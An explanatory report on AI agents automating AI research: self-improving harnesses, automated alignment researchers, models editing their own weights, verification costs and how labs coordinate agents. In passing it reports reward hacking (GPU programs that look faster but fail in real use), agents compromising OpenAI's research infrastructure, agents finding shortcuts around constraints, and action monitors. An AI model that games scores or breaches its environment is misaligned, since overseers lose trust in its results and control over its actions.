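The research agent sees a public score while it works, but its grade comes from private data it never sees, so it gains nothing by merely tuning its programs to the public data. Every agent has the same budget for each task, so a rewrite can't win by spending more.

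In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. The private data proved important because, across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score.

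The accepted changes are ones an experienced engineer might make. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring program and reread its entire history at each step. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, and every five steps it tries its best program in a different style. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a run, this makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and leaves more of the budget for further attempts.

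Other changes did less than they seemed to. The final agent has a rule against choosing a program that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over later runs, it had never changed a choice. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The researchers find it notable that AIDE² repaired the script instead of exploiting it. However, the repair means that the agent's code could affect how its own work was scored, and part of the rise in the grade may come from the repair.

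Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

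The final agent improves on the starting agent everywhere, so the gains are not just luck or overfitting. The comparison with two years of human engineering is less impressive than it sounds. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough to be due to chance. On ALE-Bench, the human-engineered agent was a weak baseline, because it did no better than the simple agent that AIDE² started from. The weather result is striking because none of the selection tasks resembled the weather task, but it comes from three runs on one task.

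Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking. They had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, then put the programs into real training runs. In 55 per cent of 38 cases, the starting agent's program looked faster in isolation but lost more than half of its advantage, or crashed, in real use. The rate was 32 per cent for the final agent and 39 per cent for the human-engineered agent, a difference of only about three cases.

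### Whether a better agent is also a better improver

The gains can compound only if a better research agent is also better at improving research agents. The eight-day run could not show whether this happens, because Weco's human-engineered agent, rather than any agent it had improved, proposed all 99 rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it run the outer loop, starting from its own code. For comparison, they had the human-engineered agent run the outer loop from the same starting point. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The final grade averaged 0.780 when the improved agent ran the loop and 0.782 when the human-engineered agent did.

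The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-engineered agent took about 40. The improved agent may have been the faster improver, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to tell and say more would be prohibitively expensive. The test may also have had too little room to show a difference. The original run ended at almost the same grade, 0.778, so about 0.78 may be close to the most any harness can get from that model on those tasks.

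The most direct test of compounding described here, the ignition test, was inconclusive. AIDE² does show that a loop can produce a better research agent.

### Agents on an open research problem

In April 2026 Anthropic tried agents on a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers intend. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

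Progress on the problem has a convenient measure, the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The student is the strong model after learning from the weak teacher, and the ceiling is the score the strong model would reach if it learned from correct answers instead. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, then the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

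According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97 per cent. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in their full report on the study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that automating "this kind of research" is already practical.

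The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started from the researchers' result. But Anthropic can easily afford the extra hours at $22 each, so the agents would have the same advantage in ordinary use.

It is much less certain whether the agents found something generally useful. Both models in the study were small by current standards, with 4 billion weights in the student and half a billion in the teacher. An outside summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, reports that the agents' method improved a production version of Claude Sonnet by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. If that figure is right, a likely explanation is that the agents found methods that suited those particular models and that dataset.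 The score did not measure transfer, so the loop would have rewarded such methods as much as general ones.

The problem was open in that nobody knew which method would work, but people had picked one with a score settled in advance. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people's only meaningful role in the study was proposing research directions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, again using public benchmarks as the score.

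### Models that edit their own weights

Rewriting a harness leaves the model unchanged. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model change its own weights without training. They blocked the calculations that ordinary training uses to adjust weights, so the model had to reason about its own faults and write code to change the weights. Fan and several co-authors are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

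The model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. It received its own graded answers to practice maths problems and could run itself up to 20 times in a session. It could use these runs to answer the same problems with and without an edit, or to read its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

In one session the model noticed that most of its wrong answers weren't wrong so much as unfinished. With a limit of 4,096 tokens (fragments of text), 80.5 per cent of its answers ran out of space, but 96 per cent of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and took the average difference as a direction, *u*. It then slightly weakened what one layer writes in that direction:

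W → W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

*W* is a matrix of weights in that layer. The edit removes 5 per cent of the layer's output along *u* and changes nothing else. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Their software tested each proposed edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions under this protocol, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, on 490 new problems, each answered eight times. It simply raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. The other two edits gained 4.0 points and 0.5 points, and the smaller gain was not significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

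Each of these sessions started from the original weights, so the gains are not cumulative. The paper presents the sessions as steady progress because each submitted edit was better than the one before, but three independent sessions would produce edits in ascending order of quality one time in six by chance. In a recursive version, the edited model would make the next edit.

The model probably didn't get much better at mathematics either. The best edit reduced the number of answers that ran out of space, which may account for most of the gain. Earlier work at MIT, which The Rio Times describes, fits this explanation. There, GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small model that tended to repeat itself endlessly, and raised the model's score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. It could not improve another small model that rarely had this problem. Fixing such a fault is useful, but most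 models don't have one that is so easy to remove.

Fan and colleagues also overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the model with random noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix, and its repairs raised the copy's accuracy to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. The copy would have reached 55 per cent if the model had not also changed 19 healthy matrices.

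Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 failed at the step where the loop decides what to keep. The versions with 4 and 9 billion weights wrote working code and ran tests, but their edits added random noise. The 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 per cent to zero. The Rio Times found no independent replication of the study as of 26 November 2026.

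### When experts judge the result

The studies above measured success by a number. Earlier projects tested agents on research that has no such measure by submitting the agents' papers to conferences. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers written by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Conference review is a weak test, however. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

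Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, devised a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good but still unpublished paper, then had researchers who had written the paper grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers that the authors had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and full web access.

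Both papers failed. The graders gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow. One grader objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one fault in the harness, but the agents resolved every other technical problem themselves. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Eleven of them predicted whether the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Nine expected this, but it did not happen. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

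The agents lacked judgement about how to proceed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. A researcher might have asked whether the test was too weak to show anything. Neither agent used even half its budget for model use, although both had identified that their papers were not good enough.

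The agents knew this because they had sent their drafts to another copy of the model and to outside review tools, and the reviews included many of the same objections that the human graders made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They hardly ever changed the data or the method, so the two papers were honest but contained little of substance.

Making the AI reviewer the scorer and running the loop until it approves a paper would solve the problem only if the reviewer can tell good research from bad. The study can't show this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. One of the outside tools also recommended accepting early drafts.

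The study's main weakness is that it covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and found nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on a single model or harness. It could still be out of date, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody has published a shadow evaluation of either.

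### The cost of checking

Scoring often takes more compute than any other part of the loop, even when a computer can do it. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this for agents that improve themselves while they work through a series of programming tasks. The "tax" is the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself rather than do its tasks, including tokens used on changes it ends up rejecting.

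| Method | What it improves | Share of the tax that goes to verification |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | The agent's harness | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | A library of reusable skills | 78.1% |
| RRSI | The agent's harness | 93.6% |

Verification here means running the agent again on tasks it has already done, to see whether a change helps. All three methods used more tokens on verification than on the tasks themselves. Based on the published totals, verification took roughly half to three fifths of all tokens. In one series, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest versions it had already kept, and 182 million on its 89 tasks.

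Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a much simpler one. After every four tasks, the agent reviewed its failures and revised a short note, which it read before later tasks. It never tested whether the note helped. This agent was at least as accurate as the others in every setting and used 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens on average.

Verification may still be worthwhile. The note-taking agent also relied on a scorer, because the benchmark told it which tasks it had failed. A bad note does limited damage, whereas a bad change to a harness can stop the agent from working at all. The series were also short, with 15 tasks in each programming project, so an expensive improvement had little time to pay for itself. Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

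Still, the study shows why automated research can take a lot of resources even when generating ideas takes few. Srikanth and colleagues likewise found that evaluating a rewrite took far more resources than proposing it. Evaluating a change to how a large model is trained takes even more, because it requires training a model.

### Why a score matters so much

A reliable automatic score makes up for poor judgement. AIDE² was wrong about 92 of its 99 rewrites, but the mistakes cost only money because the score showed which rewrites had failed. An agent with a good score only needs to have a good idea occasionally. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score, so they had to recognise their good ideas themselves, and they failed to do so.

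Broader surveys support this. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They find that researchers have demonstrated weaker improvement with less reliable evaluators. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. All but two were in fields where success can be checked by running a test or simulation, or by reproducing a known result.

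Tan and colleagues found that ease of verification predicted the number of self-improvement loops in a field even after they controlled for AI's capability in that field. Capability was no longer a statistically significant predictor once they controlled for ease of verification. Models know a lot about law, economics and history, for example, but these fields have almost no self-improvement loops. Tan and colleagues classified the fields themselves and covered only 17, so the exact figures deserve caution.

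Some of a lab's work can be scored reliably. A program is better if it runs faster and gives the same output, which a test can confirm in minutes. Most decisions are harder to score. Labs have to try out most new training methods on small models, and the weak-to-strong study suggests that the results can be badly misleading. A finished model also has to be capable, safe and affordable, and any single score that combines these qualities depends on someone's judgement of how much each one matters.

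Choosing a research question is even harder. Chen and colleagues distinguish checking an answer from the earlier problem of deciding what is worth checking. Better evaluators would help only with checking. An automated research loop can find the best method for recovering a performance gap, but it cannot discover that a different problem would have been more important.

How much this limits automation depends on how much of AI progress comes from work that a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know this share, and labs have not published enough to determine it. Even the many small gains in efficiency may depend on people first choosing the right problems and measures.

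## What makes separate AI tools into one research programme?

Separate AI tools become one research programme when one team's results change what other teams do. A lab that gives everyone the same agent still needs shared goals, a common platform, common tests, a record of past experiments, a rule for adopting improvements, a budget, and people responsible for each of these. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much they use agents, but they have published far less about how findings pass from one team to another. The most detailed account of a working programme comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose agents improve a recommendation system.

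### Tools that help one person at a time

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used to write all his code by hand in a plain text editor, without autocomplete. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he changed his mind when models began to take only a weekend to finish experiments that had taken him a week to code. He still doesn't trust them to design complex systems.

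A researcher who starts using agents in this way chooses a tool, writes prompts and scripts for one project, and learns by trial and error which tasks to delegate. The knowledge stays in private files, so a colleague on another team may spend a week arriving at the same prompt or repeat an experiment that has already failed.

An agent may also learn little from its work. *EvoRec* (Mu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) criticises agents for improving recommendation systems because they serve only as code translators and carry no method over from one round to the next. Unless someone saves a session's lessons where the next agent will read them, that agent starts from scratch.

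AI companies now sell tools that make sharing easier. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch May 2026* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's new "workspace agents", which a whole team can use and improve, with earlier agents for individual productivity. OpenAI also offers plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connections to a company's data and tools, so one person can write a procedure that hundreds of others run. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95 per cent of active users at OpenAI itself use a plugin each week, compared with 9 per cent at typical firms. The figure doesn't show how many people at OpenAI use the same plugin.

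Agent use varies widely among researchers at OpenAI, and the gap between the heaviest users and the rest is growing. The heaviest users may have jobs that suit agents better. But if part of the gap comes from know-how that hasn't spread, OpenAI could gain a lot by teaching everyone what its best users already do.

### How the same spread carries gains and errors

Suppose a team finds a change that cuts its training time by 10 per cent on the same chips. If the team uses 5 per cent of the lab's compute, the change saves 0.5 per cent of the lab's compute. If other teams adopt it until it covers 80 per cent of the lab's compute, it saves 8 per cent, which is 16 times as much.

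This assumes that the change works as well for the other teams as for the first, and that adapting it takes them no effort. Neither is likely to be quite true, but the difference between 0.5 and 8 per cent is large enough that the conclusion holds even if both are somewhat wrong.

Now suppose the change has a fault. It saves time by rounding some numbers more coarsely, but this makes the models worse at reading very long documents, a skill the team didn't test. Someone finds the fault after a month, and the lab has to repeat all the affected training.

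| Share of the lab's compute, in a month | Only the first team adopts the change | Adoption covers 80% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Saved, if the change is sound | 0.5% | 8% |
| Needed to repeat the training without the change, if it is faulty | 5% | 80% |
| Time for the savings to cover a check that takes 1% of a month's compute | 2 months | About 4 days |

The gain and the loss both grow 16-fold, so wide adoption alone doesn't make the change a worse bet, but it does make the fault harder to find. While only one team uses the change, researchers can see that its models do worse on long documents than everyone else's. Once most of the lab has adopted it, most of the models available for comparison have the same weakness.

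The last row of the table shows why a lab should check a change more thoroughly before spreading it. The check takes the same amount of compute however widely the change is used, but with wide adoption the change saves that much compute far sooner, and the check protects far more training. Removing a faulty change also won't remove all of its effects if the lab has used the faulty models to write training data for their successors or to score them.

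### A map of the work and a platform for agents

A task map lists the kinds of work a lab does and how much of each kind AI can do. It helps managers find the steps that delay everything else. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases and found that code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, it also saw notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Anthropic has published its own map, mainly to measure automation. Neither example shows managers assigning work from a map, though that would be an obvious next step.

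Maps of research work go out of date, especially when they list the tasks that people used to do. They can also draw attention to tasks that are easy to name and count. For example, getting two teams to agree on what a dataset should contain may matter more than any listed task, but it is unlikely to be listed separately.

A shared platform runs the agents of many teams with the same tools, logs and permissions. The permissions set what each agent may read, change, start and spend. In August 2026, the internal platform that Anthropic uses most had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any given moment, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, which is much easier to arrange on one platform than on hundreds of private set-ups.

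If 30,000 is an average over day and night, it amounts to 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays every day. OpenAI's researchers each used 5.7 agent-workdays per day in October, and at that rate it would take almost 16,000 researchers to use 90,000. Anthropic may rely on agents more heavily, but the two companies may also be counting different things. One count could include agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish, for example. Anthropic's figure also includes engineering, not just research.

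The figure of 30,000 agents shows that Anthropic has common infrastructure on a very large scale, but the agents could all be working on unrelated tasks rather than a common plan.

A problem with a shared platform disrupts every team that depends on it. OpenAI trains its agents in containers, which are software environments where code can run without touching other systems. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service that training relied on. It later restored the service with many more restrictions, and the compute going into reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their methods. The disruption was partly a result of relying on a single service, which also let OpenAI stop quickly. If each team had built its own containers, the company would have had to find and close every one of them.

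### Common tests and a memory for failures

Common tests let a lab compare claims from different teams. If one team reports a 5 per cent improvement on its own benchmark and another reports 3 per cent on a different one, nobody can say which change is better. The teams need to use the same test and the same compute, and measure improvement from the same starting model. The drawback is that any weakness in the test affects every team, because all their agents are working to raise the same score.

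A record of experiments keeps teams from repeating each other's work. *AgentX* (2026), a report by the AgentX team on Kuaishou's system, describes such a record in unusual detail. AgentX's agents propose changes to the algorithm that picks videos for users, write the code, test the changes on live users and store the results. The record includes failed experiments, which is useful because an idea that looks new may have failed before under another name. For each one, it can hold the users affected, how the metrics changed, whether the company launched the change, and what engineers later concluded.

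The system uses the record when it ranks proposals. Each proposal receives an evidence score:

E = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + α₃e₃ + α₄e₄

The four *e* terms, each between 0 and 1, rate the support for the proposal from past experiments, documentation of Kuaishou's system, data analysis and published research. The weights, α, add up to 1 and depend on the proposal. Suppose an idea has failed before, so its rating from past experiments is 0.1, while its other three ratings are each 0.9. With equal weights it would score 0.7. But if the idea appeals mainly because it seems new, the system should give past experiments more weight. With a weight of 0.7 on them and 0.1 on each of the others, the score falls to 0.34. The full ranking also depends on the proposal's fit with the goal, feasibility and risk.

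A false entry in such a record can do a lot of damage, because many later agents will rely on it. The AgentX team warns that invented measurements and unverified explanations can corrupt the record without any visible failure. In its offline experiments with new models, the team therefore trusts a conclusion only if it meets four conditions:

- the code does what the proposal said it would do;
- a large majority of a separate panel of AI agents agrees with the approach;
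- ordinary software, and not a language model, reads the measurements from the raw training logs;
- any gain has a verified cause.

The last condition is stricter than the usual practice of keeping whatever raises the score. The system treats an improvement it can't explain as a reason to slow down. The panel is a weaker safeguard, because agents built on the same model may share a mistaken belief.

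False negatives are harder to correct than false positives. If a team adopts a change that doesn't work, later results may expose the mistake, but teams have little reason to retry a good idea that the record lists as a failure. The agents in the shadow evaluations, for example, gave up their most ambitious ideas after weak tests. An entry reading "tested, no effect" in a shared record could have discouraged every other team from trying an idea that nobody had tested properly. A useful entry therefore has to include how strong the test was.

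### How a finding enters the main training run

A lab can't try every promising change in its largest training run, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to include. The rule has to account for changes that work separately but interfere with each other. At OpenAI people make this decision, but outsiders don't know how they choose. A sensible rule would require a gain at several model sizes, replication by a second team, and a test in combination with the other candidates, though whether labs do this is a guess.

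Recommendation systems offer documented versions of such a rule. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes agents that improve YouTube's recommendations. One agent generates many changes and tests them offline against quick, approximate measures. Another tests the changes that pass on the live service, against the slower measures the business cares about. Several of the changes went into production. This arrangement works well as long as the best ideas pass the offline test.

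At Kuaishou, a human reviewer approves, revises, defers or rejects each proposal on the agents' shortlist before any agent writes code for it. New code must sit behind a switch that is off by default, so it can't affect users by accident. During the live test, a fall in certain protected measures is enough to block a change, even if its main measure improves.

A company that recommends videos can try a change on a small share of its users and switch it off the same afternoon. A frontier lab that puts a bad change into its main training run may lose weeks of training before anyone notices. The lab therefore has more reason to check changes strictly, but every further check adds to the review queue. Human review of code has already become a constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

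### Budgets and owners

Agents can start experiments far faster than a lab can supply chips to run them, so someone has to ration both compute and agent use. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use costs $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The Information quoted a prediction from OpenAI that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as the company spends on hiring them.

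A compute budget that covers only one project may do little to limit a lab's total use. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted the model to higher-security research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent. OpenAI says that this increase offset about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent, so the restriction mostly moved compute within the lab.

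Anthropic reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of its compute for AI R&D, and about 12 per cent of the compute for R&D that AI itself carried out. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because when work serves safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work. The figures show that Anthropic can track compute by purpose, which it would need to do to enforce a budget, but not whether anyone set the 6 per cent in advance or teams just happened to use that much.

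Each shared part of the programme also needs an owner. Otherwise a test that everyone uses can stay broken for months because fixing it is nobody's job. Kuaishou's engineers foresee two groups, one that works with the agents to improve the recommendation system and another that improves the agents and the models behind them. This split makes the second group responsible for the shared tools, but that group may lose track of what the first one needs.

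A separate person should be responsible for safety and have the authority to keep a change out of the main run. A manager who has promised a 10 per cent saving is badly placed to judge whether it is worth an unexplained change in the model's behaviour. For the same reason, the person who spends a company's money shouldn't also audit its books.

### Organising a whole lab around automated research

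OpenAI has made automated research a company-wide goal. In October 2025, Pachocki said that OpenAI expected to have AI with the research skill of an intern by September 2026 and of a full researcher by March 2028. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2026) reported that this goal had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years and that it brought together work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Pachocki's ultimate aim is "a whole research lab in a data center".

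A goal with a target date gives teams a reason to build parts that fit together. For example, an interpretability team might develop either a method for inspecting one model in great depth or a quicker method for checking thousands of agents. A company that plans to run a lab full of agents will value the quicker method more than it otherwise would. The articles document what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted, but not which teams moved, who reports to whom, or what work the company dropped.

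OpenAI also defines its goals and decides whether it has met them, and the wording is flexible. In March 2026, Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern* described the planned intern as a system that would handle small research problems on its own. When OpenAI announced in September that it had reached the goal, it specified well-defined tasks "under human direction". The goal for 2028 also has two versions. The stronger is an automated AI researcher. The weaker, from a company plan summarised in heeki's *moving faster than policy*, is for AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, which OpenAI could achieve without an automated researcher.

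Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the AI Scientist, instead announced a dedicated group, the RSI Lab, in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*. The lab's task is to redesign AI development with AI. It builds on earlier projects, including ShinkaEvolve, in which language models rewrite programs and keep the best versions. ShinkaEvolve found a new formula for spreading work evenly among the parts of a Mixture-of-Experts model, a design in which only some parts handle each piece of text. Sakana AI plans to use models built for agent work to power the AI Scientist, which would then build better models of that kind.

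A dedicated group has a clear owner and can follow one line of work for years, but its discoveries may stay inside it because other teams have no part in them and no obligation to use them. Sakana AI argues that self-improvement can work with modest compute, citing ShinkaEvolve, which needed only 150 attempts on some optimisation problems. But each attempt on those problems took little compute to score, so the result is weak evidence of how much compute is needed to improve a large model. The announcement is more useful for its account of failures. Sakana AI says it has seen agents find shortcuts around their constraints, and self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment. It promises to publish negative results, which would give other labs a record that usually stays inside one company.

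Kuaishou is the only one of these companies to report results for a complete loop. Over three weeks, three AgentX workers turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready to launch. The company estimates that the changes raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561 per cent and were worth more than 100 million yuan a year in revenue. Compared with an engineer working by hand, the system ran eight times as many experiments at once and produced 3.7 times the business value. Since value rose less than half as much as the number of simultaneous experiments, counting the agents a programme runs can overstate what it achieves.

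The AgentX team also says that output per worker doubled every week and that the system delivers "compounding returns". Three weeks is too short a period to support this. New systems improve quickly while their engineers fix the obvious faults, and a few doublings don't show whether growth will continue. AgentX uses general-purpose language models to improve a recommender, and a better recommender doesn't make those models better at research, though the system does use its experience to rewrite its agents' instructions.

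### Central coordination or freedom to experiment

The main argument for central coordination is that it helps teams adopt each other's improvements. Most of the value of a general improvement comes from its use by teams that didn't discover it, and they are unlikely to adopt it if they have never heard of it or can't compare it with what they already use. Central coordination also prevents duplicate work and gives the lab one place to enforce permissions or stop the agents.

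One argument for leaving teams alone is that a new method often loses at first to an old one that engineers have tuned for years. If every idea has to win on the common test straight away, the lab will collect small refinements and miss larger changes. Researchers also know things about their own problems that a central group doesn't, such as which benchmark no longer measures anything useful.

Agents make variety more important. When every team uses the same model and record of past experiments, their agents may well propose similar ideas and make similar mistakes. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the best agent from AIDE² support the case for variety, at least by analogy, since both pursue several lines of work at once.

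The two sides differ over how far the lab can trust its common tests. If the tests catch nearly everything that matters, central selection is efficient and fairly safe. If they miss important faults, teams that work differently may be the only ones able to reveal the problem. The winning method in the weak-to-strong study reportedly did almost nothing for a production model, so a lab would be rash to assume that its tests catch nearly everything that matters.

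A lab can control some things centrally and leave others to its teams. Permissions and entry to the main training run are good candidates for central control, because one team's mistake there can harm everyone. Early experiments are better left to the teams, with a small budget they can use without approval. AgentX has a modest version of this, marking each idea as ready to build, in need of a preliminary check, or worth keeping for later, so that immature ideas don't block the queue or get lost.

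A lab can also preserve some variety on purpose. In the adoption example, if teams using 5 per cent of the compute keep the old training method, the lab gives up a saving of 0.5 per cent. In return, it has some models trained without the change and a chance of noticing a fault that all the others share.

### How much outsiders can see

The best-documented features of these programmes are quantities, such as how many agents a lab runs, how much researchers use them and how the lab divides its compute. Their inner workings mostly have to be inferred. Anthropic, for example, examined Slack messages and other internal documents to estimate the share of its research that AI was leading, so it evidently has work records that it can search for measurement. It is reasonable to suppose that its agents also search these records before starting an experiment.

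AI companies disclose different amounts about how they use AI internally. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his argument on data about OpenAI and Google, and says he makes little use of Anthropic's data because it has released less detail. However, Anthropic has given at least one outside organisation much closer access than the public has, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company.

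The public may learn little even when evaluators have access. METR, which tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If details of how a lab uses AI in its research would help a competitor, outsiders probably know least about the most effective arrangements.

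## What slows a lab down once agents write the code and run the experiments?

When agents make coding much faster, the remaining steps limit how fast the lab moves. Someone still has to review the changes, choose which ideas deserve a large experiment, wait for chips and fit the results together. The best measurements of these constraints come from two large studies of ordinary software development. Reviewers' workload doubled in one, while in the other developers' coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent but they released only about 30 per cent more software.

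### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the overall speed-up, S, when one part of a job becomes faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that this part took, and *s* is how many times faster it has become. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a research cycle, and agents make it 8 times as fast. Coding now takes 5 per cent of the original cycle time and everything else still takes 60 per cent, so the whole cycle is 1.54 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 per cent would remain, so the cycle could be at most 1.67 times as fast.

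Increasing the speed of coding from 8 to 16 times its original rate would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.54 to 1.6 times, because other work already fills 92 per cent of the shortened cycle. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as they did before, but agents can make them longer. If review grows from 10 to 20 per cent of the original cycle time because there is more code to read, the overall gain falls from 1.54 to 1.33. At 45 per cent, the gain would disappear.

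Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes. A lab runs many projects at once, and a researcher can start a second while the first waits for review, so total output may rise by more than the law suggests. This works only if reviewers can keep up. Reviewers who can read 50 changes a day but receive 60 will be 200 changes behind after 20 working days.

### Code review

Anthropic describes its queue for human review as a sign of Amdahl's law. The company expects that once Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, people will stop writing code and only review it. Human review would then limit the pace of development unless it also became faster.

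Anthropic's automated reviewer is one response. A test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's existing checks had missed these bugs, so the result is good evidence for adding the reviewer to human review, but much weaker evidence for replacing human review. If people catch 80 of 100 bugs, an automated reviewer that finds a third of the remaining 20 reduces the number missed to about 13. But the test doesn't show how many of the other 80 the reviewer would find on its own, or how many false alarms engineers would have to read.

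A software company that isn't a frontier lab provides a much fuller record. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can inspect before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

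He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. A simple comparison of users and non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Only part of this rise came from AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which removes changes that affected everyone in a given month, is that AI made each developer 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as developers used it more. The size of that later gain is uncertain, because having more work under way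 may itself lead productive developers to use AI more.

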